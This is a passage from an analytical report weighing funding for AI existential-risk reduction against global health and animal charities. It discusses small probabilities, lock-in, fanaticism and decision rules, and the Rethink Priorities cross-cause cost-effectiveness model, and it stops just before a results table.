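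Forecasters have considered extinction from AI less likely than researchers have. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the median forecaster with a strong track record put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. These figures are old and leave out permanent disempowerment. Even so, 18 percent is less than fifty times 0.4 percent. Estimates of how much spending can reduce the risk, and of how long success would last, differ by far more.

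### How much risk a given sum removes

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance, over the next hundred years, of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion would remove at least 1 percent of that risk. That gives the 1-in-100,000 reduction mentioned at the start of this report, or 10⁻⁸ per $1 million. Todd's estimate for extinction risk in general implies 10⁻⁷, and Tarsney's deliberately low figure is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

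Tarsney thinks his figure could reasonably be several orders of magnitude higher, because it is an average over a thousand years and money spent early should achieve more than the average. Early money can pay for the best projects while few people are funding them, and it can help prevent disasters that would happen before later money arrived.

All these figures are judgements, since nobody has measured how much existential risk any past grant removed.

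### The links multiplied together

The following illustration uses round numbers, all of them assumptions. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent, that $1 billion removes a thousandth of that risk, and that smaller sums remove proportionally less. Then $1 million changes the outcome with probability

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in 20 million. Suppose also that the whole field, over its lifetime, removes a tenth of the risk. It changes the outcome with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200.

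The table also includes an assumed chance that, if the work prevents a catastrophe, the difference lasts at least a million years. This chance is one in a million in one column and 10 percent in the other.

| | Prevents a catastrophe | Prevents it and lasts a million years, at one in a million | Prevents it and lasts a million years, at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
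| Whole field | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The figure 5 × 10⁻⁹ appears twice, for different reasons. The single grant's figure is small because $1 million is a small part of what the problem needs, so a larger budget would raise it. A larger budget would hardly raise the figure for the whole field, which is small because success would almost certainly not last. In the smallest figure, 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, the size of the grant and the doubt about persistence each reduce the probability by a factor of a million, while the risk of catastrophe reduces it by only a factor of twenty. Replacing 5 percent with the researchers' latest median of 10 percent would double every number in the table, which is too small a change to settle the question.

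Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier ones. Thorstad criticises a calculation about pandemics for multiplying separate estimates of the risk and of the length of the future, although the future tends to be short when risk is high. A similar mistake is possible with AI risk. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, alignment is hard, the risk is 9 percent, and $1 billion removes 1/10,000 of that risk. In the other, alignment is easy, the risk is 1 percent, and $1 billion removes 19/10,000 of it. The average risk is 5 percent and the average share removed is 1/1,000, as in the illustration. But the average reduction in risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the 5 × 10⁻⁵ that comes from multiplying the averages. If money instead removed a larger share of the risk where the risk was higher, multiplying the averages would underestimate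 the reduction.

### How little credence in lock-in is enough

The chance of million-year persistence depends almost entirely on whether something like lock-in happens. Suppose nullifying events arrive at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per year with lock-in and 10⁻³ per year without it. A difference then has a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years if lock-in happens and practically no chance otherwise. So the two persistence columns in the table correspond to credences in lock-in of roughly one in a million and 10 percent.

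If c is the credence in lock-in, the difference lasts on average

c × 100 million years + (1 − c) × 1,000 years.

| Credence in lock-in | Expected duration | Share that comes from lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 0% |
| One in a million | 1,100 years | 9% |
| One in 100,000 | 2,000 years | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 101,000 years | 99% |
| 10% | 10 million years | 99.99% |

A credence of one in 100,000 in the lower rate is enough to account for half of the expected duration. If people also settle space, the work is worth about 10¹⁵ times as much at the lower rate as at the higher one, on Tarsney's settlement figures, so a credence of less than one in a quadrillion in the lower rate would account for half of the expected value.

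Lock-in accounts for a larger share of the expected duration when its probability is 10 percent than when it is one in 100,000, so a large share alone can't make a calculation fanatical. The difference is in how likely lock-in is. If a government knows that its spending will prevent a catastrophe, a 10 percent probability of lock-in also gives it a one-in-ten chance of securing millions of years, and people undergo surgery and start companies at odds like that. At one in 100,000, half of the expected duration comes from something that almost certainly won't happen.

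A very small credence is also harder to support with evidence. Two people who have studied the arguments for lock-in might put its probability at 3 percent and 30 percent, but the expected duration is at least 3 million years either way. Someone who puts it at one in 100,000 would find it hard to explain why it isn't one in 100 million, at which lock-in would add only one year to the thousand. Whether the effect is large or negligible would then depend on a number that nobody can defend.

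There is no sharp line between these cases. The technical case for lock-in makes one in 100,000 look too low, but it doesn't establish a probability of 10 percent. The table leaves out the possibility of a bad lock-in.

### One donor's probability or everyone's

Even at 10 percent, the donor who gives $1 million has only a one-in-200-million chance of making a million-year difference. The size of that chance doesn't matter to someone who simply maximises expected value. If the field spends $100 billion, as it would at the illustration's rate, it achieves 100,000 times as much as the donor at 100,000 times the cost, so the value per dollar is the same. But someone who gives very small probabilities little or no weight has to decide whether to consider the donor's chance or the field's.

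Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Their main reply is that the probabilities are not small enough for this to be a problem for society as a whole. Nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and they estimate that spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times higher. They find it less clear whether the probabilities are too small for an individual donor.

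People sensibly wear seat belts because of a one-in-a-million chance, but this doesn't show that the chance of a very long future is that large. If the probability of persistence is one in a million, spending $1 billion on AI risk work has only a 1-in-100-billion chance of making a million-year difference.

Supporters of AI risk work often defend individual donors by comparing a donation to a vote. The one-in-20-million chance in the illustration is of the same order as common estimates of the chance that one vote decides a large national election, and few people call voters victims of Pascal's mugging. Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream longtermist projects without also ruling out voting, seat belts or safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it would be naive to dismiss longtermists as victims of a mugging, but equally naive to put extinction risk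 above everything else on the basis of a one-in-a-quadrillion probability.

Voting is a good comparison for the size of a grant's contribution but a poor one for how long its effect lasts. A winning candidate almost always takes office, so a decisive vote is very likely to have at least some of its intended effect. If a grant prevents an AI catastrophe, its effect still has to last through everything that happens later. Past elections also provide a record of how often results are close, and there is no such record for grants.

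### Kosonen's defence

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen asks whether people who ignore very small probabilities can reject longtermism on that basis. She considers three arguments for doing so and rejects them all.

One objection is that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to worry about. Kosonen replies that Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten over the next hundred years, far above any reasonable cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. It can't be right to apply the cut-off separately to ever narrower possibilities, such as extinction by asteroid between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon, because even a near-certain extinction could be made negligible that way.

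Another argument is that the future is too small once people ignore unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen compares spending $10,000 on bed nets, which would save 2.5 lives, with spending it to reduce each of three existential risks. She uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI and similar published figures for the other two risks, and assumes a population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years.

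| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in risk | Future lives needed to match the nets | Expected lifespan of humanity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

Humanity can expect to last at least 265 years if its extinction risk is no more than 0.38 percent a year, or about 31 percent a century. Even most pessimists think the risk is lower than that. If Kosonen's inputs are right, AI safety beats the nets even without lock-in, space settlement or a future of a million years. But this depends heavily on what the money achieves, and with Tarsney's p, the required lifespan would be about 90 million years.

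The remaining argument is that one donor is so unlikely to make a difference that they should ignore the possibility. Kosonen replies with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have many inexpensive defences, each of which will probably fail. If there were a million defences, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of working, launching them all would almost certainly save the planet. But if everyone in charge of a defence ignored chances that small, nobody would launch anything. Kosonen concludes that people should plausibly consider what they can achieve together, and that together they have a non-negligible chance of preventing extinction.

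A commenter on *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a forum post about the paper, doubts that a utilitarian can appeal to the collective chance of success. Utilitarians compare the outcomes of the options they have. A donor can choose what to do with $10,000, but not what everyone else does with $1 billion, so it is unclear why the larger sum's chance of success should affect the decision. The commenter discusses two possible answers, each of which requires people to accept a controversial theory just to justify a donation. Rule utilitarianism tells people to follow the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. Evidential decision theory treats a person's choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, so a donor who gives can expect others to give too. The commenter suggests instead that it may simply be wrong to ignore small differences in probability,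 in which case a donation can be justified without the collective chance.

Pooling also works only to the extent that attempts can succeed or fail separately. The defences in Kosonen's example can, so each launch adds to the total chance of success. But if a million people each pay Pascal's mugger, he is no more likely to have magic powers, and every payment depends on his having them. AI risk work has elements of both. More grants can fund more attempts at alignment, but the value of every attempt depends on whether AI is dangerous and whether a good outcome would last.

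It is also unclear which group's probability of impact a donor should consider. Georges-Louis de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. If the chance of persistence is 10 percent, the whole field in the illustration has a 1 in 2,000 chance of making a million-year difference, which is above his threshold, while a group that gives $1 billion has a 1 in 200,000 chance, which is below it. If the chance of persistence is one in a million, every group is below the threshold, because even removing the entire 5 percent risk would have only a 1 in 20 million chance of making a million-year difference.

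## Decision rules that limit the pull of small probabilities

Buffon's cut-off is one of several rules that would prevent very small probabilities from determining what people should do. The rules have very different implications for AI risk work, and the easiest way to see this is to apply them all to the same choice.

A donor can fund a near-term grant that saves 1,000 lives for certain, or an AI grant that has a one-in-a-million chance of averting human extinction. If the AI grant succeeds, there is a 99 percent chance that humanity dies out fairly soon anyway, so the benefit is 8 billion lives. There is a 1 percent chance that humanity has a long future, so the benefit is 10¹⁶ lives. The AI grant's expected value is

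10⁻⁶ × (0.99 × 8 × 10⁹ + 0.01 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 10⁸ lives,

which is 100,000 times that of the near-term grant. All but about 8,000 of those lives come from the long future, which the grant has only a one-in-100-million chance of securing.

### Trimming the tails

A rule that ignores every outcome below some probability can ignore every possible result of a good bet. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, starting at −1. If the highest prize is $1 million, the average prize is about $500,000, but each result has a chance of slightly less than one in a million. Someone who ignored all results that unlikely would see no reason to play.

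Tail trimming, which Tarsney calls tail discounting, avoids this problem. It removes a fixed amount of probability from the best and worst outcomes, as does his measure of how far a ranking depends on the tails, so it doesn't matter how finely someone divides those outcomes. In Pruss's game, removing a millionth of the probability from each end would hardly change the average.

The AI grant will almost certainly make no difference, but it has a 10⁻⁶ chance of saving 8 billion lives or, if there is a long future, 10¹⁶. Ignoring the best outcomes, up to a total probability of 10⁻⁸, removes the long future and leaves an expected value of about 8,000 lives, still more than the near-term grant saves. Raising that cutoff to 10⁻⁶ leaves nothing, because it removes the grant's whole chance of success. If the long future had a 50 percent chance instead of 1 percent, the grant's expected value would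 be 5 billion lives. The smaller cut would then remove only 2 percent of that value, while the larger cut would still remove all of it.

The choice of threshold therefore matters a lot, and proposals vary widely. The philosopher Bradley Monton bases his on the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, and doubles with each further flip. The expected prize is infinite, but Monton would pay only $50 to play. As Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains, this implies a threshold of about one in two quadrillion. That would leave the AI grant's value almost unchanged, while Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would reduce it to zero.

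The discussion so far applies trimming to the difference the donor makes, but a donor could instead apply it to how well the whole world turns out. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 percent without the AI grant and 4.9999 percent with it. In both cases, the long future is the best outcome and has a probability of about 0.95 percent. Removing the best millionth lowers the value of both options equally, so the grant is still worth 10⁸ lives. Removing the best 1 percent would eliminate the long future, but the grant would still be worth the 8,000 lives from the shorter one.

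Tarsney illustrates this with a 50 percent risk of extinction. If someone could reduce that risk very slightly, trimming the outcomes would barely change how much they should sacrifice to do it. He thinks people should ultimately care about how well things turn out rather than how much they contributed. On that view, trimming gives donors little reason to reject AI risk work unless the risk itself is tiny.

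### Extra weight on the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, ignores nothing but lets people give more weight to bad outcomes. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains how it works. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to a better one. It multiplies each gain by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes, from worst (x₁) to best (x₃), the value is

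x₁ + r(chance of at least x₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(chance of x₃) × (x₃ − x₂).

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected value. Someone who wants to avoid risk might use r(p) = p², so that an even chance of saving 100 lives or none is worth 25 lives instead of 50.

Under the squared rule, a small increase in a probability p counts 2p times as much as it does in expected value. The AI grant raises the chance of survival from 95 percent to 95.0001 percent. Extra probability at that level counts 1.9 times as much, so the 8,000 lives from the shorter future become about 15,000. The long future has a chance of less than 1 percent, so extra probability there counts only 0.019 times as much, and the long future's contribution falls from 10⁸ lives to 1.9 million. The near-term grant is still worth 1,000 lives, because it adds 1,000 lives to every outcome.

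Outcome risk aversion can therefore favour preventing extinction, which is unlikely but is the worst outcome in this example. It also gives less weight to the chance of an exceptionally good future, but not nearly enough to change the ranking here. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. At that limit, using the power function r(p) = p^2.585, the AI grant is still worth about 180,000 lives.

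This changes if survival could lead to something worse than extinction. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and survival has a 70 percent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40, but the squared rule gives

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2.

Richard Pettigrew uses a simplified model to argue that people who want to maximise total welfare should support voluntary human extinction if morality requires them to be very risk-averse. He takes this as a reason to doubt that anyone should set priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever follows.

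The claim that morality requires risk aversion comes from Buchak. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave some less intense pain in either case. Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should normally choose ice. Since nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk either, she argues that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious.

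Mogensen replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk does not support Pettigrew's conclusion. In one of his examples, two people can each have a welfare of 5, or they can flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The flip is certain to produce a higher total (11 instead of 10), so Pettigrew's rule, which applies risk aversion to total welfare, ranks the flip higher. But if both people apply the squared rule to their own welfare, the flip is worth only 2.75 to each, and neither would choose it.

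Someone could instead calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare and add up the results. But this would sometimes mean choosing an option that is certain to produce less total welfare, which people who want to maximise total welfare can't accept. The method also fails when the choice affects who will exist, because on Mogensen's view a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they never exist. He tests one way to fix this and finds that adding a person with a life worth living lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.55.

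This is a good reply to the claim that everyone must be risk-averse on behalf of future people, but it doesn't apply to a donor who is risk-averse about the future for some other reason. For that donor, the result depends on how likely a terrible future is. Lowering that probability from 30 percent to 20 percent in the illustration would raise survival's score from −2 to 28.

### Extra weight on making no difference

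A donor can also apply the squared rule to the difference the grant makes. The AI grant is then worth

(10⁻⁶)² × 8 × 10⁹ + (10⁻⁸)² × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1 life,

and the near-term grant is a thousand times better. For someone who is risk-averse about the world, extinction is the bad outcome, and it is unlikely. For someone who is risk-averse about making a difference, the bad outcome is wasting the money, and with the AI grant that is nearly certain.

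Even difference-making risk aversion doesn't always count against the AI grant. If the chance of a long future were 50 percent, the grant would be worth 2,500 lives under the squared rule, more than the near-term grant, but only half a life under the steeper function at Buchak's limit.

Weighted linear utility, a rule from Bottomley and Williamson, considers the size of gains and losses as well as their order. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies it to the difference an action makes, so that worse effects count for more in proportion to their size. Suppose making no difference has a weight of 1, saving x lives a weight of 1/√x, and costing x lives a weight of √x. The weighted average for the AI grant is then about 1.1 lives. If the grant also had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, the average would be hugely negative, even though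 success would be a thousand times more likely than extinction.

The table shows what the AI grant is worth, in lives, under each rule. The near-term grant is worth 1,000 throughout.

| Rule | Long future has a 1% chance | Long future has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 million | 5 billion |
| Trim 10⁻⁸ from the difference made | 8,000 | 4.9 billion |
| Trim 10⁻⁶ from the difference made | 0 | 0 |
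| Trim 10⁻⁶ from world outcomes | 100 million | 5 billion |
| Squared rule, world outcomes | 1.9 million | 4.75 billion |
| Squared rule, difference made | 1 | 2,500 |
| Weighted linear utility, difference made | 1.1 | 50 |

The AI grant loses only under rules that evaluate the difference the donor makes. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that risk aversion about that difference conflicts with true benevolence, which is a desire for the world to be better. They suspect that many people who prefer global health to existential risk work as the less risky option are relying on this kind of risk aversion without noticing.

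Suppose that if a donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world will be worth 20 on heads or 10 on tails. Option B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails, so the world will be worth 10 or 30. Both options have an even chance of leading to 10, but B's other result is 30, while A's is 20. Philosophers say that B stochastically dominates A, because B is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. Yet a donor who applies the squared rule to the difference each option makes will choose A, which scores 10 against B's 7.5.

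Groups can do even worse. Suppose two donors can each fund a risky project that saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two projects will succeed. Each could instead fund a safe project that saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. Under the squared rule, the safe project scores 1.5 and the risky one scores 1, so both donors choose the safe project. Together they achieve the equivalent of saving three lives, when funding both risky projects would have saved four for certain.

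Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling these preferences immoral, and they discuss whether a desire for a meaningful life might justify them. That desire could be a legitimate reason for a donor to prefer malaria nets, but it concerns the donor's own life and doesn't show that nets do more good.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The example treats one in a million as a known chance, but real donors have to estimate the chance. Ambiguity aversion is extra caution when the probabilities are uncertain. One method Rethink Priorities uses is to calculate an action's expected effect under many different estimates and give extra weight to the worst results.

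Suppose a donor thinks the AI grant is equally likely to lower the risk of extinction by three in a million or to raise it by one in a million. The average is a reduction of one in a million, as before. But if the donor gives the pessimistic estimate more than 75 percent of the weight, the grant becomes worse than doing nothing. A longer future doesn't change this, because it increases the possible harm and the possible benefit in the same proportion.

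Ambiguity aversion has much less effect if the worst possibility is that the grant does nothing. If the two estimates were a reduction of two in a million and no reduction, a donor could give 99 percent of the weight to the second and still value the grant at 2 million lives. So the rule matters most for AI work that could backfire, such as research that might speed up dangerous capabilities. Greaves and colleagues add that ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes, like risk aversion about it, can lead a group of donors to a worse result than they could have achieved together.

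Hayley Clatterbuck, who wrote Rethink Priorities' defence of rounding down, thinks it is sometimes permissible to treat unreliable small probabilities as zero. She distinguishes known chances, such as the 1-in-38 chance of a particular number at roulette, from probabilities that express uncertainty about how the world works. The evidence for the second kind can be too coarse to separate similar probabilities. A weather forecaster, for example, may be able to tell a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent one, but not 11 percent from 12. If the evidence can't distinguish one in a billion from zero, she argues, people may be allowed to act as if the probability were zero.

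This gives a reason for putting a threshold in one place rather than another, without requiring the rules of rational choice to change below it. She concedes that some arbitrariness remains. If someone is 75 percent confident that a probability is above the level that matters for a decision, it isn't clear whether they are uncertain enough to justify rounding down.

She finds the asteroid example from Kosonen's work the hardest case for her view. If a defence's chance of working might be anywhere from zero to 1 in 900 million, rounding down to zero could mean ignoring an opportunity to save everyone. Her best reply is that people may choose which probability in the range to act on, and should choose a higher one if underestimating the chance would be much worse than overestimating it. Rounding down is more acceptable when errors in both directions could be equally serious, for example if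 terrorists might steal the defensive missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

This defence works better against some small probabilities in AI risk work than others. If a grant's chance of success is tiny only because the grant is small, that chance is no vaguer than the estimate for the whole field. A one-in-a-million credence in lock-in is a direct guess about how the world works, so the case for rounding it down is stronger.

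### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to avoid a special rule for small probabilities by requiring only that people reject stochastically dominated options. This requirement seems far too weak to settle most choices. For example, neither saving 1,000 lives for certain nor making the AI grant dominates the other, because the grant could save billions but will probably save nobody.

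But the value of the world also depends on many things the donor can't affect, and nobody knows how those will turn out. Tarsney shows that adding this background uncertainty can make an option with higher expected value dominant.

In one of his examples, a gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25 percent. Considered alone, it never dominates doing nothing, because it might kill someone. Now suppose the rest of the world adds or subtracts an unknown number of lives, which is 95 percent likely to be within 500 of zero. If that number follows one common type of probability distribution, the gamble dominates doing nothing once p is above 25.2 percent. Anyone who accepts dominance then has to choose almost exactly as if they were maximizing expected value, even if they dislike risk.

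Dominance is much less demanding when the payoff is large and improbable. If the gamble might save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive once p is above 0.025 percent, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing until p is above 0.3 percent, about twelve times as high.

The same reasoning gives an approximate threshold for choices between a sure benefit and a tiny chance of an astronomical one. Saving s lives for certain shifts the whole range of possible totals up by s. This raises the chance of reaching any particular total by at most about s divided by the spread of the range, which Tarsney measures by the width of its middle half. An astronomical gain with probability p raises the chance by about p wherever the world would otherwise have fallen short. The long shot is therefore compulsory only if

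p > s ÷ spread, approximately.

Below that threshold, a donor may choose either option, however large the prize. Pascal's mugger therefore can't oblige anyone to hand over a wallet simply by promising more.

In the running example, s is 1,000 and p is one in a million, so the AI grant becomes compulsory if the spread is above roughly a billion lives. The calculation assumes that the background is independent of what the grant does. Projections of how many people have yet to be born seem to vary widely enough, from about twenty billion to 10⁴⁵, but they fit this assumption poorly because the number depends heavily on whether humanity goes extinct. Uncertainty about the welfare of past wild animals, or of beings in other galaxies, would fit it better. People who don't count these things when judging how good the world is may have a much smaller spread.

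Tarsney considers his choice between existential risk work and public health borderline under this rule, and his estimates suggest why. For the existential risk grant to be compulsory, the spread would have to be about 3 × 10²⁰ lives if the chance of an astronomical payoff is 10⁻¹⁸, but only about 3 × 10¹⁰ lives if the chance is 10⁻⁸.

### The costs of rejecting and accepting fanaticism

People who reject fanaticism have to say where small probabilities stop mattering. Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism uses a series of bets, which Rethink Priorities illustrates with numbers. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 is better than saving one life for certain. Saving 10 billion times as many with a probability of 0.999998 seems better still. The series can continue if saving enough additional lives always makes up for such a drop in probability. Each bet's probability is roughly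 the square of the one before, so after about 25 steps the chance of saving anyone is only a few in a quadrillion.

If each bet is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), the last bet is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, someone has to give up transitivity or claim that past some point in the series, no prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower probability. That point could be vague or unknown, but it seems odd that it would exist.

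Tarsney has an argument that needs weaker assumptions. He notes that trimming world outcomes isn't enough to reject fanaticism completely. Bounded utility, which caps how much value can count, isn't enough either. A rule he calls quantile discounting would be enough. It orders each option's possible worlds from worst to best, compares the two lists position by position, and ignores any advantage that covers only a tiny part of the list. In the running example, the AI grant leads to a better world in only about a millionth of the positions, so the rule can favor the near-term grant.

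Such choices cause trouble when they add up. Imagine a lottery with a million tickets, one of which will win, and a person who follows a rule that ignores differences of one in a million. Someone offers this person a trade that saves one extra life whichever ticket wins, but loses 1,000,001 lives if ticket number one wins. Following the rule, the person accepts, and then accepts the same trade for ticket number two, and so on for every ticket. Whichever ticket wins, the million trades together save a million lives and lose 1,000,001, so the world is certain to be one life worse off than at the start, even though each trade was an improvement according to the rule.

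That is strong evidence against a rule that always ignores small differences, though with a threshold of one in a million, any such cycle takes at least about a million steps. It doesn't prove that fanaticism is correct. Tarsney observes that the arguments for fanaticism by Wilkinson, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and by Jeffrey Sanford Russell need more controversial premises. Some assume that a choice shouldn't depend on the value of things it doesn't affect, and others restrict how much people may dislike risk. Beckstead and Thomas, like Russell, also give arguments against fanaticism and don't commit to either conclusion.

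Fanaticism has its own problems. Someone who maximises expected value would have to pay any finite price to play the St. Petersburg game, although three quarters of players win $4 or less. If infinite payoffs are possible, any chance of one outweighs every finite benefit, and two options that both offer such a chance count as equally good, even if one is far more likely to produce the payoff.

The future may be too uncertain to have an expected value. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence supports a distribution like the one in the Pasadena game, where the total depends on the order in which you add up the outcomes. If he is right, maximising expected value would not settle the choice between the AI grant and the near-term grant. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that can rank such options and preserves the case for longtermism, but he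 also draws an argument for risk aversion from them.

Tarsney recommends a position between fanaticism and its opposite. People can have incomplete preferences, so that in some cases they prefer neither the sure benefit nor the long shot, but don't consider the two equally good either. A donor may then choose the near-term grant without having to believe that everyone should. In the lottery, a person who sticks to the preferences implied by their earlier choices could accept 999,999 of the trades but would have to refuse the last one.

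## Models that rank AI risk work against global health and animal welfare

The odds and payoff of the AI grant in the last section were invented. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities released the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a calculator for comparing existential risk projects with health and animal charities on a single scale.

### How the 2023 model works

The model reports each project's cost-effectiveness as DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000. For global health, it uses existing estimates, such as GiveWell's, and puts a range around them. Cash transfers to poor households avert about 2 DALYs per $1,000, and a charity that just meets GiveWell's standard for funding averts about 21. Rethink Priorities' staff say such figures are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

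For animals, the model starts with the size of a farmed population, then estimates what share of it a campaign would reach and how much suffering that would prevent. It converts that suffering into human terms, adjusting for the probability that the species is sentient and for how intense its experiences could be.

An existential risk project may lower or raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for a few decades, or have no effect. Risk then returns to the level it would have had anyway, so any reduction lasts only one period. Users of the model set the extinction risk for each later era. The benefit is the extra years of human life, including those saved by preventing disasters that would kill many people but not everyone.

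Users enter a range for each uncertain number. The computer draws a random value from every range, along with a random outcome for the world, and calculates the result. It repeats this 150,000 times. In most draws, a risk-reduction project achieves nothing, because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. In a few draws it saves humanity, and in a few others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

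By default, the model excludes everything after the year 3023. The staff disagreed about the cut-off and settled on a thousand years as a compromise. One commenter thought a thousand years was far too short for longtermists, but several times too long for anyone who wanted a common-sense case for AI risk work.

With a cut-off of a thousand years, a population of ten billion would live roughly 10¹³ years of life in total. In the earlier illustration, $1 million had a 5 × 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. That would save 500,000 years of life in expectation, or 500 per $1,000, which is more than twenty times GiveWell's standard. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10⁻⁸ gives 100 per $1,000, and Tarsney's 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.0002. All three figures are slightly generous, because they assume that humanity would otherwise survive the whole thousand years. So even with this cut-off, AI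 risk work can be much better or much worse than global health work, depending on how much risk the money removes.

### Why the result changes sign

If users extend the model to a much longer future, existential risk projects have the highest expected value on inputs that the staff find plausible. But 150,000 draws are too few to show this reliably, because the average swings between positive and negative from one set of draws to the next and stabilizes only after billions of draws.

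A commenter explains the problem with simulating a project that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting extinction. A set of 150,000 draws will contain 1.5 successes on average, and about 22 percent of sets will contain none. The value of a success varies enormously, so a single extreme draw usually determines the average. If the project does harm in a quarter of the draws where it has any effect, the extreme draw will be harmful in about a quarter of the sets.

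Some of the noise comes from the method of calculation, so a negative average in one set is not evidence that the work does more harm than good. The commenter suggests estimating the value of avoiding extinction separately and then combining it with the project's effect on the odds, which would remove much of the noise. But a donor still faces a single outcome, and more computing can't correct the ranges people entered.

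### Tails and hidden links

The result depends mostly on how long humanity's successors last and how fast they spread through space, as in Tarsney's settlement model. The value of each individual life matters much less. Rethink Priorities found that if users give fast expansion any chance at all, existential risk work has an extremely high expected value, almost regardless of how small that chance is.

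The result then depends on where each range ends and what shape it has, and there is little evidence about either. In the discussion of the model, a commenter compares two common shapes, one in which a future ten times as large is only a tenth as likely and one in which every tenfold step is equally likely. If the future will contain between 10¹⁰ and 10⁵⁰ lives, the first shape gives an expected future of about 10¹² lives and the second gives about 10⁴⁸. Raising the upper limit to 10⁵¹ adds less than 3 percent to the smaller figure but makes the larger one nearly ten times as big. Someone who picked the second shape because it seemed neutral would therefore have decided the ranking by their choice of upper limit.

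The model also draws every input independently. Rethink Priorities warns that this could reverse the answer if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, with futures worth 1 and 1 million. A project raises the chance of survival by five in a million in the first world and lowers it by one in a million in the second. On average, it raises the chance by two in a million. Multiplying that by the average value of the future gives a gain of about 1, but the true expected value is a loss of about 0.5.

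The staff know of no particular reason to expect such a link for existential risk projects in general. The link is easier to imagine for AI work, because research that accidentally speeds up AI could do the most damage in scenarios where AI is powerful enough to settle space quickly.

Some readers object that extending the time limit raises only the estimated value of existential risk work. The model counts that work's long-run effects but takes the benefits of health and animal charities as given and leaves out their long-run effects. These charities could also affect the far future, for example by changing economic growth or how people treat animals. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a change of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the chance of extinction would equal 250 expected lives, the number that $1 million saves through bed nets. Nobody knows whether nets raise or lower that chance. This uncertainty is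 a good reason to distrust any ratio of many trillions to one between AI risk work and nets, but it doesn't show that nets are better.

### Duffy's study of risk aversion

The same team also asked what happens to the ranking when donors don't simply maximise expected value. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities applied several of the rules from the last section to three kinds of work:

- in global health, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and campaigns for road safety laws in poorer countries;
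- in animal welfare, campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical programme to reduce ammonia in their water;
- in existential risk, a riskier project and a safer one.

The riskier existential risk project is less likely to have any effect and less certain to help rather than harm, but its effects are larger if it works. Duffy assumes that the effects of each of these projects last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years, with 90 percent confidence in each case. In Tarsney's terms, an average lifespan in the shorter range means a λ between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per year, and one in the longer range means a λ between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year.

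The table shows most of her results per $1,000. I have converted them from powers of ten, so they are approximate.

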